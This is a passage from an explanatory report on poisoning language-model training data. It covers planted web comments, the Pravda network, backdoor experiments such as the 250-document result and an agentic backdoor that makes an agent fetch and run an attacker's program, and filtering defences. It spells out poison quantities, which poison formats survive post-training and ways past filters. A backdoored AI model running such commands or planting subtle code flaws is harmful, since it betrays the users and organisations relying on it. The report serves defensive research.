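A more direct measure is to have the extraction program leave out comments, or mark them so that developers can filter them separately. Removing comments also removes useful material, such as corrections below a software guide. Developers can compare an older crawl of a page with a newer one and treat comments that appeared in between as riskier, although a patient attacker can post early enough to appear in both. Website owners can require accounts, limit how fast people post and remove repetitive comments, but this is extra work for them and mostly benefits developers they don't know.

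### How planted comments changed the models

Graf and colleagues also trained five small models on web text from Dolma 3, to which they had added comments favouring one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus. Using pairs of statements that differed only in which company they praised, they measured how often each model assigned a higher probability to the statement praising the favoured company. They tested three pairs of companies, with 20 new examples for each. The table shows the increase in this rate, in percentage points, over a clean model of the same size. The poison rates are shares of tokens, and post-training used only clean data.

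| Weights in the model | 0.001% poison, before post-training | 0.001% poison, after | 0.1% poison, before post-training | 0.1% poison, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 3.0 | 1.8 | 18.6 | 7.4 |
| 260 million | 6.5 | 4.2 | 19.6 | 4.9 |
| 709 million | 11.1 | 1.5 | 20.7 | 0.9 |
| 1.3 billion | 11.2 | 2.3 | 19.0 | 2.6 |

Before post-training, the larger models were no more resistant than the smaller ones. At the low poison rate they were more susceptible, probably because their larger training sets contained more poisoned text. A rate of 0.001% meant about 26,000 poisoned tokens for the smallest model and 520,000 for the largest.

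Post-training removed more of the effect in the larger models. At the high poison rate, 40% of the effect remained in the smallest model and 14% in the largest. Since each score is based on 60 examples, the two or three points left in the largest model may be due to chance.

This is encouraging, but the largest model in the experiment was small by current standards, and a preference for one manufacturer is not a backdoor. Changing such a preference also seems to take far more than 250 comments. At roughly 50 tokens per comment, 520,000 tokens are about 10,000 comments. With a 0.13% chance of inclusion, an attacker would have to try nearly eight million pages to get that many comments into the corpus.

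### Authentic pages with hostile content

Hashes and signatures on web pages do not help if the publisher is the attacker, because a propaganda site can sign a false article and leave it unchanged for ten years. Similarly, a valid signature on a model does not show that its training data was clean.

The NSA and five other agencies from the United States, Australia, New Zealand and the UK acknowledge in *AI Data Security* (2025) that crawled pages have no trusted original to compare with, and no curator who would notice a malicious edit. They recommend content credentials, signed records of a file's origin and edits, but note that these alone cannot show whether the content is true. They advise organisations not to use crawled data they cannot examine properly until some kind of trust infrastructure exists.

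For developers that do use crawled data, the agencies recommend checking for consensus across websites, an idea from Carlini and colleagues. A developer might accept a caption for a picture only if many websites use it, which would force an attacker to poison many sites. But one owner can run many sites. The pro-Russian Pravda network has more than 190, according to *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), a paper on a multilingual model. A developer would therefore have to count independent publishers instead of sites, which is hard because propagandists often hide who owns their sites. Consensus also removes true statements that appear in only one place, such as those in the manual for an unusual printer.

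Sometimes the problem is easy to see. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) presents a collection of 118 million articles from state media and finds that such outlets make up as much as 17.8% of all web data in Uyghur. Most of these pages are probably what they appear to be, but a developer must still choose between excluding them, which shrinks an already small corpus, and training the model on a good deal of government messaging.

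ETSI recommends recording each page's address and collection date. Developers can also keep a hash of the page's extracted text, the version of each filter it passed, and a searchable index of all the collected text. *Going over Fine Web with a Fine-Tooth Comb* (Altemir Marinas, Kucherenko and Kucharavy, 2025) describes such an index for finding problematic content in FineWeb. If someone exposes a propaganda site, a developer with an index can find the site's articles, including copies on other sites, and remove them before the next training run, but the index doesn't show which of the other pages are hostile.

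### Insiders, contractors and user feedback

When a company fine-tunes a model on its own data, it can control who writes to the data set. The NSA and its partners recommend protecting data against insiders and intruders from the moment it arrives. The original version should carry a digital signature, and anyone who later changes the data should sign the change. A signed, append-only database should record the history, so that no single person can alter the data unnoticed.

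A common way to build such a record is to include the hash of the previous entry in each new one:

hₙ = H(hₙ₋₁, entryₙ)

Here H is the hash function and hₙ the hash stored with entry number *n*. If someone changes entry 500, its hash changes, and so does every hash after it. An administrator could recompute all of them, so the company should also keep a copy of the latest hash on a machine that the administrator cannot reach.

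At the help desk, this could work as follows:

1. When staff close a ticket, the software stores its hash with the names of the people who wrote the question and the answer.
2. If somebody corrects the answer later, the software adds the correction as a new entry with that person's signature and keeps the old entry.
3. A second employee approves tickets for training. Nobody can approve their own answers.
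4. Before fine-tuning starts, the software checks every hash and signature. If one is wrong, it stops, and the team audits the whole database, as the NSA advises.

Tickets contain personal information that the company may have to delete, so the permanent record should hold only hashes, names and dates, with the text in a separate store. After a deletion, the record still shows that a ticket existed and who removed it.

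A dishonest staff member can still sign a harmful answer, but the company can use the record to find that person's other answers and retrain the model without them.

Contractors who write worked examples pose the same problem and are often less supervised. Suppose a contractor writes 500 examples and poisons five of them. If a reviewer reads 50 at random, the chance of seeing at least one poisoned example is about 41% (1 − 0.9⁵), and the reviewer still has to recognise it. Reading all 500 would ensure that the reviewer sees every poisoned example, but might take almost as long as writing them. A company can reduce the risk by dividing each topic among several contractors, so that no one person writes all the examples about password resets, for instance. It should also ask the supplier who wrote each example, since a signature from the supplier alone would not identify a dishonest worker.

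Even more people can contribute user feedback. If a company trains its assistant on employees' thumbs-up ratings, anyone with several accounts can teach it to prefer a bad answer. The NSA and its partners say that user feedback needs the same protection as other training data, and that the model needs retesting each time it is trained on such data. The company could also count only one rating per person per topic and exclude ratings from outsiders.

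Microsoft shut down its chatbot Tay after only 16 hours, as *Large Language Models as Search Engines* (2025) recounts. Tay's offensive posts were public and hard to miss. A company that collects ratings for six months before training on them gets no such warning, but it has time to examine the ratings first.

The agencies' guidance on interpreting changes in a model's performance could mislead. They suggest that a gradual change probably means the input data has drifted from the training data, and that an abrupt change more likely means an attack. This rule may catch crude attacks that lower the quality of all answers, but not a backdoor or an insider who adds a few examples a month.

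The guidance also tells customers to ask suppliers to certify that their training data contained no known compromised data. This is reasonable, but a supplier that has never checked its data for poisoning can truthfully certify that it knows of none.

### The Pravda network and other real attempts

Most of the attacks described so far are experiments or estimates. Carlini and colleagues looked for signs that anyone had already used expired domains to poison image data sets. In Conceptual Captions 3M, they found one domain whose owner and pictures had both changed, but the new owner was only showing advertisements. In LAION-400M, about 183 million pictures had changed by August 2022. They checked a sample of a few thousand domains and found nothing malicious, but a careful attacker could have owned domains they did not check.

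The best-known suspected case involving text is the Pravda network, which republishes material from Russian state media and other pro-Kremlin sources. The French agency VIGINUM exposed it in February 2024, and it published 3.6 million articles that year, according to *TildeOpen LLM*. The Decoder reports that one of its sites had fewer than 1,000 visitors a day. *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), a study by the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab, describes the network as almost certainly intended to influence language models. The evidence is circumstantial. Publishing millions of pages for so few readers makes sense if the pages are meant for machines, but those machines could also be ordinary search engines.

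A chatbot might repeat a claim from a Pravda article because it found the article in a web search, or because its model learned the claim in training. Reports often confuse the two. Meduza's *Russian disinformation network flooded training data to manipulate Western AI chatbots* (2025) covers a study by NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation. The headline mentions training data, but the article quotes a NewsGuard passage about the chatbots' "retrieved data".

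NewsGuard tested ten chatbots on 15 false stories from the Pravda network and reported that 33% of the answers repeated the false claims. Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, criticise the study for not publishing all its questions and for counting some answers as repeating a claim when they had identified it as disinformation. They asked four chatbots 13 questions, four times each in both Manchester and Bern, and collected 416 answers. Only 21 answers (5%) supported a false claim, and 34 (8%) cited a Pravda site.

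Nearly all the citations came in answers to narrow questions about details that reputable media had not covered. The researchers attribute this to "data voids", subjects on which a search finds little except poor sources. They argue that successful manipulation of the models would have shown up in answers to all kinds of questions. This argument is weakened by the fact that a propagandist may deliberately target subjects nobody else has written about. The researchers also note that people can create data voids on purpose.

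Their figures also don't show where most of the false answers came from. Only four of the false answers used a Pravda link as support, so the other 17 must have had another basis. Gemini 2.5 Flash gave the most false answers, but nearly all the Pravda links came from Copilot. Gemini may have learned the claims in training, found them on other sites or agreed with the question.

DFRLab looked for Pravda's articles in training data instead. Common Crawl contained 37 pages from the network's English-language site in November 2024 and about 40,000 a year later. Even if all 40,000 were in a single crawl of two billion pages, they would make up only 0.002% of it. But they could make up a large part of a model's training data on an obscure subject.

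Being in Common Crawl does not mean that a page reaches a model, so the lab also tested a model directly. It gave Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large model without post-training, the first sentence of an article and checked whether the model continued with the original text. This could not work for Pravda, because the model's training data ended in December 2023 and most of the network's articles are newer. The lab tried older material instead:

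| Source | In Common Crawl | What the model reproduced |
|---|---|---|
| A 2023 article about supposed biological laboratories in Ukraine from RT, a Russian state broadcaster | At least 17 copies in 2023 | The article, almost word for word |
| Reliable Russian News, part of the covert Doppelgänger campaign | Nearly 10,000 pages | Nothing |
| Articles on sites in Glassbridge, a network of Chinese public relations firms | Empty pages, because the text loads by script | Nothing |
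| A Chinese state broadcaster's press release, which Glassbridge sites also carry | Readable text | The release, almost word for word |

State propaganda had therefore reached the training data of at least one widely used model. But RT publishes openly, and both the article and the press release could have got there without a hidden campaign. The test also doesn't show that the model would present the claims as true. It completed a text it had memorised, and might have answered a direct question about the laboratories correctly. The failures are just as hard to interpret. Meta's filters may have removed Reliable Russian News, or the model may have trained on it without memorising it.

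Asking the same questions with web search switched off helps separate the two effects. If a false claim disappears, it came from retrieval. If it remains, it may come from training, but it may also be a guess or a repetition of what the question implied. Training two otherwise identical models, one with the network's pages and one without, and comparing their answers would settle this, but it is affordable only for small models and very expensive for large ones.

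A provider can block a site from its chatbot's search results within a day, but may have to retrain a model that has learned the site's claims. *TildeOpen LLM* excluded the Pravda network and other domains under EU sanctions from its training data. This takes little effort, but the list of domains needs constant updating because the network's operators can register new domains for a few dollars each.

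## How much poisoned data changes a model

An attacker who gets pages into a training corpus still needs enough of them to change the model. Early experiments measured this amount as a share of the corpus. In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (2024), Zhang, Rando and colleagues planted backdoors by poisoning 0.1% of the pretraining data. The backdoors had several aims, such as making a model produce nonsense or answer harmful requests.

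If an attacker always needed to poison 0.1% of the training data, larger models would be harder to poison, because developers train them on more text. Under a common rule of about 20 tokens per weight, developers would train a model with 13 billion weights on 260 billion tokens. The attacker would need 260 million of those tokens, or about 155,000 documents of 1,680 tokens each. For a corpus of 10 trillion tokens, the attacker would need about six million documents. But Zhang and colleagues trained models of different sizes on the same amount of text, so their results do not show whether the number of poisoned documents has to grow with the corpus.

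### 250 documents at every size

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested this by fixing the number of poisoned documents instead of their share of the training data. Their experiment, run by Anthropic and two British institutes, gave Graf and colleagues their target of 250 documents. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights from scratch, using 20 tokens per weight. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on twice as much text, so the corpora ranged from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. For each of the eight combinations of model size and corpus size, they scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the corpus. They ran each setup three times with different random seeds, for a total of 72 models.

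The backdoor was meant to make the model produce meaningless text after a trigger phrase and behave normally otherwise. The researchers measured this with perplexity, which is how hard a text is to predict. A perplexity of 20 means that each token was, on average, as hard to guess as one of 20 equally likely options. They had each model continue 300 passages with and without the trigger, and compared the perplexity of the continuations. An increase of more than 50 meant the text was noticeably garbled.

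With 100 documents, the attack failed. With 250, the increase exceeded 200 at every model size by the end of training. The poison rates behind this result are very low:

250 documents × 1,680 tokens = 420,000 tokens

420,000 ÷ 260 billion ≈ 0.00016% for the largest model

420,000 ÷ 12 billion = 0.0035% for the smallest model at 20 tokens per weight

The largest model's poison rate was therefore about 22 times lower than the smallest model's and about 600 times lower than the 0.1% in the earlier work. The poison had much the same effect on the largest model as on the smallest. The backdoor appeared at a similar stage of training in all models, after training on a similar number of poisoned documents.

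A second set of tests used Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion weights whose developers published saved copies from throughout its training. The trigger was meant to make the model switch from English to German. Souly and colleagues resumed training from the halfway point and varied the poison rate between 0.1% and 5%. Again, success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples used in training. Adding the poison about a quarter of the way through training, halfway through or just before the end made little difference, so earlier training on clean text did not protect the model.

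How the poisoned examples are spread through the training data matters somewhat. A model processes its training data in batches and adjusts its weights once per batch. When many poisoned examples were in the same batch, the attack needed more of them in total. The researchers suspect that the model needs a certain number of separate adjustments to learn the behaviour. In the most extreme test, every example in a batch of 1,024 was poisoned, and the backdoor worked well after four such batches, or about 4,000 examples. Clustering is unlikely to hinder a real attacker much, because developers usually shuffle their data, which spreads the poisoned examples out.

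### Poisoned examples in fine-tuning

The same pattern appeared in fine-tuning, where data sets are much smaller. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model that normally refuses harmful requests, to comply when the request contained a trigger. They varied the size of the data set from 1,000 to 100,000 examples, and the number of poisoned examples they needed hardly changed. They fitted this formula to the results:

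S = 0.86 × n^(−0.86^b)

Here S is the attack success rate, n is the total number of examples and b is the number of poisoned ones. To keep S constant as the data set grows, the attacker has to keep 0.86^b × ln n constant. Going from 1,000 to 100,000 examples multiplies ln n by 5/3, which the attacker can offset with only ln(5/3) ÷ ln(1/0.86) ≈ 3.4 more poisoned examples. The researchers caution that other formulas could fit the same data.

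They also fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's public service, again with a switch to German as the backdoor. The attack success rate passed 80% with between 50 and 90 poisoned examples, whether the data set held 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000. That is 5–9% of the smallest data set but only 0.05–0.09% of the largest. The number needed depended more on the learning rate, which sets how strongly each batch changes the weights. Twenty poisoned examples were enough at the highest rate they tried, while the lowest required 90.

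A large archive of tickets therefore gives the help desk little protection. At 2,000 tickets a month, the company collects 24,000 a year. A dishonest staff member who writes two poisoned answers a week would add about 100 in that time, or 0.4% of the total, which would have been enough in these experiments. The results apply less clearly to an outsider who can only open tickets, because the researchers wrote both the questions and the answers in their poisoned examples.

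### What further clean training removes

A model that has learned a backdoor may lose it if training continues on clean data. When Souly and colleagues tried this with the poisoned Pythia models, the attack success rate fell slowly. In one test it declined roughly with the logarithm of the number of training steps, so each further drop took longer than the last. The speed also depended on how they had spread the poison, even though all the backdoors had worked almost perfectly at first. They compared only three arrangements and did not draw a general rule. Clean data worked better in fine-tuning. When all the poison came first, 100,000 clean examples afterwards brought the success rate close to zero.

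Souly and colleagues also imitated the safety part of post-training by teaching the poisoned models to answer German questions in English, the opposite of the planted behaviour. About 100 such examples reduced the attack success rate in GPT-3.5 Turbo to below 30%, and a longer run brought it close to zero in Pythia. This test probably makes post-training look more effective than it is, because the training targeted the planted behaviour, which a real developer usually doesn't know. The researchers say they have not established whether such backdoors survive realistic post-training.

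Earlier results were mixed. Zhang and colleagues found that the backdoor that made their models produce nonsense survived post-training, but those that unlocked harmful answers mostly did not. One plausible reason is that safety training includes many harmful requests paired with refusals, which directly counter the second kind of backdoor, but no examples that address nonsense after a strange phrase. Hubinger and colleagues (2024) found that backdoors were more likely to persist in larger models, but they had planted theirs by fine-tuning rather than in the pretraining data.

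### A backdoor that makes an agent run a command

*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested a more dangerous behaviour in models that went through a full post-training process. The attacker can add text to the pretraining corpus but knows nothing about the developer's methods and cannot interfere with any later stage. The attacker wants the trigger to make an agent run a command that downloads a program from the attacker's server and starts it. The attacker can replace that program at any time, and so can choose the harm after planting the poison.

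The researchers trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion weights from scratch on 100 billion tokens of web text, of which up to 0.1% was poison. They then post-trained the models using only clean data. They started with about 140,000 worked examples, half of them general and half about using a command line, plus some examples of safe answers. Next they trained the models on 9,369 pairs of better and worse answers, and then used reinforcement learning on 200 command-line tasks.

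The study compared two types of trigger. One was a string of characters that does not occur in normal text, so the attacker has to place it where the agent will read it, for example on a web page. The other was file paths that contain a certain company's name. The attacker doesn't need to plant these, because they already exist on that company's computers and its employees will mention them in their requests.

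The researchers also wrote the poison in two ways. Some documents demonstrated the behaviour in sample conversations, while others stated in prose that the trigger calls for the command. The table shows results for a poison rate of 0.1%, measured after all post-training and averaged over three training runs. In the columns for 32 attempts, the attacker succeeds on a prompt if the agent produces the command at least once.

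| Weights | Trigger | Stated in prose, 32 attempts | Stated in prose, one attempt | Demonstrated, 32 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | Ordinary text | 13.1% | 0.7% | 0.0% |
| 1.7 billion | Ordinary text | 51.9% | 10.9% | 0.3% |
| 4 billion | Ordinary text | 92.7% | 50.9% | 3.2% |
| 0.6 billion | Rare string | 2.1% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| 1.7 billion | Rare string | 4.0% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| 4 billion | Rare string | 10.5% | 1.8% | 0.0% |

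Hu and colleagues justify the 32 attempts by noting that a deployed agent encounters the trigger many times and the attacker needs only one success. That is reasonable for an attacker seeking any way into a large company, but the figure for one attempt better describes the risk in a single task. With the rare string, the successes were also concentrated on a few prompts. If every attempt had an independent 1.8% chance of success, about 44% of the prompts would have produced the command at least once in 32 tries, but only 10.5% did.

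Clean post-training did not remove the backdoor. In the largest model with the ordinary-text trigger, the success rate over 32 attempts was 30.2% after pretraining, 92.0% after the worked examples, 91.3% after the preference data and 92.7% after reinforcement learning. The researchers attribute the jump to the worked examples, which taught the model the format in which an agent receives requests and issues commands. A freshly pretrained model hasn't yet learned that format, so they think the backdoor was present but couldn't fully show. The 30.2% figure is very uncertain because the rate ranged from 1.3% to 85.0% over the three runs.

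In tests, the trigger worked as well with file paths that did not occur in the poisoned data as with those that did. Without a trigger, the poisoned models produced the command in at most 0.06% of their answers after post-training. Models trained without poison never produced it, as expected, because their training data did not contain the attacker's address.

The difference between the two triggers is harder to interpret because they came with different kinds of request. The researchers put the rare string into simple tasks such as finding files, and excluded requests to download or install anything. They put the file paths into requests to set up software, and one published example asks the agent to use a remote set-up script. An agent given that request is much closer to downloading something even without the trigger. The controls did not include set-up requests with a different company's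 path, so the experiment cannot show how much of the gap between 92.7% and 10.5% is due to the trigger itself, or whether the model would also have contacted the attacker's server during other set-up jobs.

Hu and colleagues conclude that larger models are more vulnerable to poisoning. In their main experiment, however, models of all three sizes trained on the same 100 billion tokens, including the same poisoned documents. The results suggest that a larger model learns more from a given set of poisoned documents. This fits the finding of Souly and colleagues that a fixed number of poisoned documents still works when the corpus grows along with the model. Hu and colleagues' results do not show that the success rate would keep rising if the corpus grew too.

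### Why stating a rule outlasted demonstrating it

The demonstrations did badly even though they looked more like the situation in which the agent was supposed to misbehave. Hu and colleagues suggest that this is because the model learns different things from the two kinds of document. Sample conversations train it to respond to a certain input with a certain output. Post-training also consists largely of conversations, so it can overwrite this habit with better ones. Prose teaches the model what looks like a fact about how some system works. Post-training doesn't correct this supposed fact because it covers how to use tools but not the fact itself.

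People can behave in a similar way. A new help-desk employee who has picked up a colleague's habit of skipping a form may drop it after a training course, but one who believes that a certain printer needs a certain driver will keep installing that driver unless the course mentions the printer.

Earlier work on synthetic document fine-tuning gives the idea some support. In that work, researchers changed what a model believed by training it on many documents that treated a false statement as true. But the poisoning experiment did not test the explanation directly. The demonstrations used 32 publicly known conversation formats, none of which matched the finished agent's format, because the attacker was not supposed to know it. This mismatch may be part of why the demonstrations failed. Repeating the experiment with the matching format would help to separate the two explanations, and so would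 adding clean documents that contradict the false rule.

Looking for suspicious conversations in web data is not enough, because the more durable poison looked like ordinary technical writing.

### How overall quality falls as poison increases

Poison can also make a model worse in general, without any trigger. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-Training Data Poisoning*, studied how fast this happens. They trained pairs of models that were identical except that one had poison in its training data, and compared their perplexity on clean text. The relative increase, Δ, roughly followed a power law:

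Δ = (perplexity of the poisoned model ÷ perplexity of the clean model) − 1 ≈ C × ε^a

Here ε is the poison rate, C sets the size of the damage, and the exponent a determines how quickly the damage grows as ε rises. If a is 2, cutting the poison rate to a tenth cuts the damage to a hundredth. If a is 1, the damage falls to a tenth, and if a is 0.5, only to about a third. In the experiments, a was not a whole number, and both a and C changed with the size of the model and the length of training.

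This is surprising because a simple calculation gives exactly 2. Suppose a model has a single weight, θ, and that its loss (the measure of error that training reduces) is ½θ² on clean data. The best value is then θ = 0. On poisoned data, let the loss be ½(θ − m)², so the poison pulls the weight towards m. Training on a mixture minimises

(1 − ε) × ½θ² + ε × ½(θ − m)²

The minimum is at θ = εm, so the weight moves in proportion to the poison rate ε. Its loss on clean data rises from zero to ½ε²m². This increase is proportional to ε² because the clean-data loss curve is level at its lowest point, where a small change in the weight barely raises the loss.

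Halder and colleagues prove that the same holds for models with any number of weights, provided the loss is smooth in a strict mathematical sense and the clean model sits at a proper minimum. A fractional exponent therefore means at least one of these conditions fails. Stopping training early is not enough to explain a fractional exponent, because a model that hasn't reached the minimum is still on a slope, where a small step can raise the loss in proportion to its size, and that would give an exponent of 1.

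Their explanation starts from directions in which changing the weights hardly affects the loss. Clean data hold the weights only loosely in these directions, so a little poison can push them a long way. It takes a long time to learn anything there, however, and the length of training determines how many of these directions matter. As training continues, the remaining error on clean data shrinks at a rate described by a number β, while the influence of the poison grows at a rate described by γ. At the point where the two effects balance, the exponent is

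a = 2β ÷ (β + γ)

For example, a is about 1.33 when β = 2 and γ = 1. The formula gives fractions only if nearly flat directions are common enough, a condition the researchers describe as a heavy-tailed distribution. They found signs of one in a model with 168 million weights trained on 3 billion tokens.

The argument is less firm for real language models than for the simplified ones the researchers could solve exactly. They acknowledge that it depends on assumptions nobody has confirmed, including that training stops at about the right time for the two effects to balance. They also used higher poison rates than the backdoor studies and do not claim that the law holds at very small rates. If it holds there with an exponent below 2, removing most of the poison from a corpus improves the model's general quality less than the simple calculation suggests.

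### Why average quality does not reveal a backdoor

A developer who watches for a loss of quality on clean test data will miss a backdoor, because such data rarely contain the trigger. If a share p of the test tokens follows a trigger, and the loss on those tokens rises by d, the average loss rises by only p × d. Suppose one token in ten million follows the trigger, and the model then produces complete nonsense, which raises the loss on that token by about 10. The average loss rises by 0.000001, and perplexity by 0.0001%. If the trigger is invented and appears nowhere in the test data, the average loss doesn't rise at all.

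The poisoned documents are too few to noticeably damage the model's other answers. At the poisoning rate of 0.00016% in the largest model of Souly and colleagues, the power law with an exponent of 1 and a C of 10 would give an increase in perplexity of about 0.0016%. An exponent of 2 would give a far smaller increase.

In two studies, poisoned models scored close to clean ones on ordinary tasks. Souly and colleagues ran a poisoned Pythia model and the original on eight standard tests of language and reasoning. The poisoned model scored one percentage point lower on one test, and the scores on the others differed by at most 0.6 points in either direction. Hu and colleagues' poisoned models with 4 billion weights averaged 58.5% on general tests after pretraining, against 58.3% for a clean one. After post-training, the models poisoned with prose chose the right command slightly more often than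 the clean model (67.2% against 64.6%) but were slightly less likely to reproduce the whole command exactly (11.5% against 11.9%).

Testing a model with phrases that resemble the trigger is also an unreliable way to find a backdoor. In one of the Pythia tests, heavily concentrated poison at first made the model switch to German after similar phrases as well as after the trigger. The model mostly stopped responding to the similar phrases once it had trained on more clean text, but the trigger still worked in many cases. Early poisoning therefore gives an attacker a more precise but somewhat weaker backdoor.

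### When the count matters and when the share does

In the agent experiments, Hu and colleagues tried 250 poisoned documents in five runs, with both kinds of trigger and all three model sizes, and none of the agents produced the command after post-training. These results do not support the impression, created by the results of Souly and colleagues, that 250 documents are enough to plant any backdoor. The table shows the runs by Hu and colleagues with the rare string and smaller amounts of poison. Each figure is the success rate over 32 attempts after post-training, from a single training run.

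| Poisoned documents | Weights | Corpus, in tokens | Poison rate, by tokens | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 0.6 billion | 15 billion | 0.0003% | 0.0% |
| 250 | 1.7 billion | 40 billion | 0.0001% | 0.0% |
| 2,500 | 0.6 billion | 15 billion | 0.003% | 0.1% |
| 2,500 | 4 billion | 100 billion | 0.0005% | 1.4% |
| 50,000 | 0.6 billion | 15 billion | 0.07% | 0.6% |
| 50,000 | 1.7 billion | 40 billion | 0.025% | 20.8% |
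| 50,000 | 4 billion | 100 billion | 0.01% | 0.8% |

Neither the number of documents nor the poison rate explains these figures. With 50,000 documents, the attack worked far better on the middle-sized model than on the larger or smaller one. The most likely reason is chance, since even at the full 0.1%, the three runs of the largest model ranged from 3.8% to 20.0%. The result at 0.0005% suggests that a small amount of poison can affect a finished agent, but 1.4% of about 1,000 prompts is only about 14, and another run might have given none.

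The documents also differed in length, with about 200 tokens each in the agent experiment and 1,680 in the earlier study. The agent experiment's 2,500 documents would therefore total about 500,000 tokens, close to the 420,000 in 250 of the longer ones, whereas 250 short documents would total only 50,000. Nobody has established whether the effect on a model depends on the number of documents, the number of tokens or how often the trigger appears, so "250 documents" is not a precise threshold even for one kind of backdoor.

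What probably matters most is how much clean text deals with the same thing as the poison. If k poisoned documents and m clean ones concern a subject, the attacker supplies this share of what the model reads about it:

r = k ÷ (k + m)

No clean text contains an invented trigger phrase, so m is zero and r is 100%, and adding more clean text does not contradict the poison. This is the case in which a fixed number of poisoned documents works. For an unusual printer with 500 genuine pages, 250 poisoned pages make up a third of the material. For a company with two million genuine pages, the same 250 make up about 0.01%. If the corpus grows tenfold with the same mix of subjects, the attacker's share falls to under 5% for the printer and about 0.001% for the company, but stays at 100% for the invented phrase.

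This would explain why Graf and colleagues needed far more than 250 comments to shift a model's preference between two well-known manufacturers. It also suggests that ordinary-text triggers lie in between, since a corpus may contain genuine pages with similar file paths.

Halder and colleagues found a related contrast in a simplified model that they solved exactly, in which each training example provides information about one of many separate features. If there are only a few clean examples per feature, a single poisoned one can dominate the feature it hits, and the damage grows as ε^(q/(q+2)), where q describes how common extreme examples are. If every feature has many clean examples, they dilute the poison, and the damage grows as ε^(2−2/q). For q = 2, the exponents are 0.5 and 1, so reducing the poison to a tenth reduces the damage to about a third in the first case and to a tenth in the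 second. The calculation concerns general quality rather than backdoors, but the reason for the difference is much the same, in that poison does most harm where there is little clean data to counter it.

A low poison rate is reassuring for general quality and for well-covered subjects, but not for backdoors. In a corpus of 10 trillion tokens, a limit of 0.001% would allow about 60,000 poisoned documents of the length Souly and colleagues used, or 240 times as many as they needed to create a backdoor.

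The number of poisoned documents needed also determines who could carry out an attack. A poison rate of 0.1% in the agent experiment meant about 500,000 short documents. Graf and colleagues estimated that a comment on a random page has a 0.13% chance of being included, so an attacker would have to try nearly 400 million pages to place that many documents, or about two million pages to place 2,500. An organisation with its own websites, such as the Pravda network, has an easier task until developers recognise the sites and exclude them.

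### What remains untested at the size of current models

The largest model in these experiments had 13 billion weights and was trained on 260 billion tokens of text, and its backdoor only made it produce nonsense. The largest that went through realistic post-training as an agent had 4 billion weights. Hu and colleagues point out that current frontier models are orders of magnitude larger, and expect them to be at least as vulnerable. The trends support that expectation, but they cover only three or four small model sizes and may not hold for larger ones. Pretraining is so expensive that a direct test is unlikely outside the companies that build such models.

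The training process differs too. Many developers now add a stage between pretraining and post-training in which the model sees a larger share of high-quality text. Nobody knows whether this stage would wear down a backdoor, as clean training slowly did in Pythia, or have little effect because the text never mentions the trigger. Souly and colleagues also used about 20 tokens per weight for their larger models and tried twice that amount only for the two smaller sizes, so their results are weak evidence about models that train for much longer.

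Both backdoor studies put poisoned data directly into the training set, so they measure only its effect once it is there. Assessing the overall risk also requires estimates of how much poisoned data gets past the crawler and the filters.

The planted behaviours were also simple. A model that writes nonsense, changes language or repeats a fixed command only has to link one pattern to another. Hu and colleagues mention a harder case they did not test, a coding agent that adds a subtle security flaw suited to whatever program it is editing. Such a backdoor might take many more documents to plant, or might not survive post-training. It would also be harder to contain. A firewall that allows only listed sites would stop the help-desk assistant from downloading the attacker's program, but a flaw in a script the assistant writes for a member of staff needs no connection to the attacker's server.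 Only somebody who reads or tests the script could catch it.

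## Filtering poisoned data and training despite it

A few hundred poisoned documents can be enough to plant a simple backdoor, so developers have good reason to look for them before training. Suppose 250 of the billion documents in a corpus are poisoned, and a filter catches 99% of them but wrongly flags 0.1% of the clean ones.

| | In the corpus | Flagged | Left after deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
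| Poisoned documents | 250 | 247 or 248 | 2 or 3 |
| Clean documents | About 1 billion | About 1 million | About 999 million |

Deleting everything the filter flags removes only a thousandth of the corpus, but reading it all first is impractical. At a minute per document, one person would need nearly 17,000 hours, or about ten years, to read a million flagged documents, and only about one in 4,000 would be poisoned. The developer can therefore delete the poison without losing much data, but will probably never find out that somebody planted it.

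A second, more careful filter could shorten the list. If it caught 90% of the poisoned documents on the list and wrongly flagged 1% of the clean ones, about 220 poisoned and 10,000 clean documents would remain. One person could read those in about a month. This works only if the second filter doesn't repeat the first one's mistakes.

An attacker can respond to a filter by planting more poisoned documents. If the filter catches a share *c* of them, the attacker has to plant *n* ÷ (1 − *c*) to get *n* through. For example, getting 250 documents past a filter that catches 99% requires planting 25,000. This is a real obstacle for someone who posts comments on random pages. With the 0.13% chance of inclusion that Graf and colleagues estimated, the attacker would have to try about 19 million pages, compared with 190,000 without the filter.

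However, a filter's catch rate applies only to the kind of poison used to measure it. Graf and colleagues assume an attacker who can run publicly released filters before posting anything. Attackers with their own site control the whole page, so they can choose to publish only pages that pass the filters.

Filters delete some kinds of clean documents more often than others, which can increase the proportion of poisoned documents on a topic. Suppose a corpus contains 500 genuine pages about an unusual printer and 250 poisoned ones. If the filter misses the poisoned pages but deletes half of the genuine ones because they are full of part numbers, the attacker's share rises from a third to a half.

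### Removing duplicates and badly written pages

Most developers already remove duplicates and low-quality pages to improve the model, and this removes any poisoned documents among them with no extra work. To find exact copies, the software computes a hash of every document and keeps one document per hash. To find near-copies, it splits each document into short overlapping runs of words and deletes documents that share most of their runs with another.

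Deduplication removes poison if the attacker pasted the same text many times. It had no effect on the comments that Graf and colleagues planted, presumably because each comment was on a different page. Hu and colleagues had a language model write their poisoned documents on 10,000 topics in up to 50 styles, so few would have been alike.

A quality filter is usually a small classifier trained on examples of good and bad pages to score new ones. Developers delete pages that score below a threshold, which removes poisoned pages only if they are badly written.

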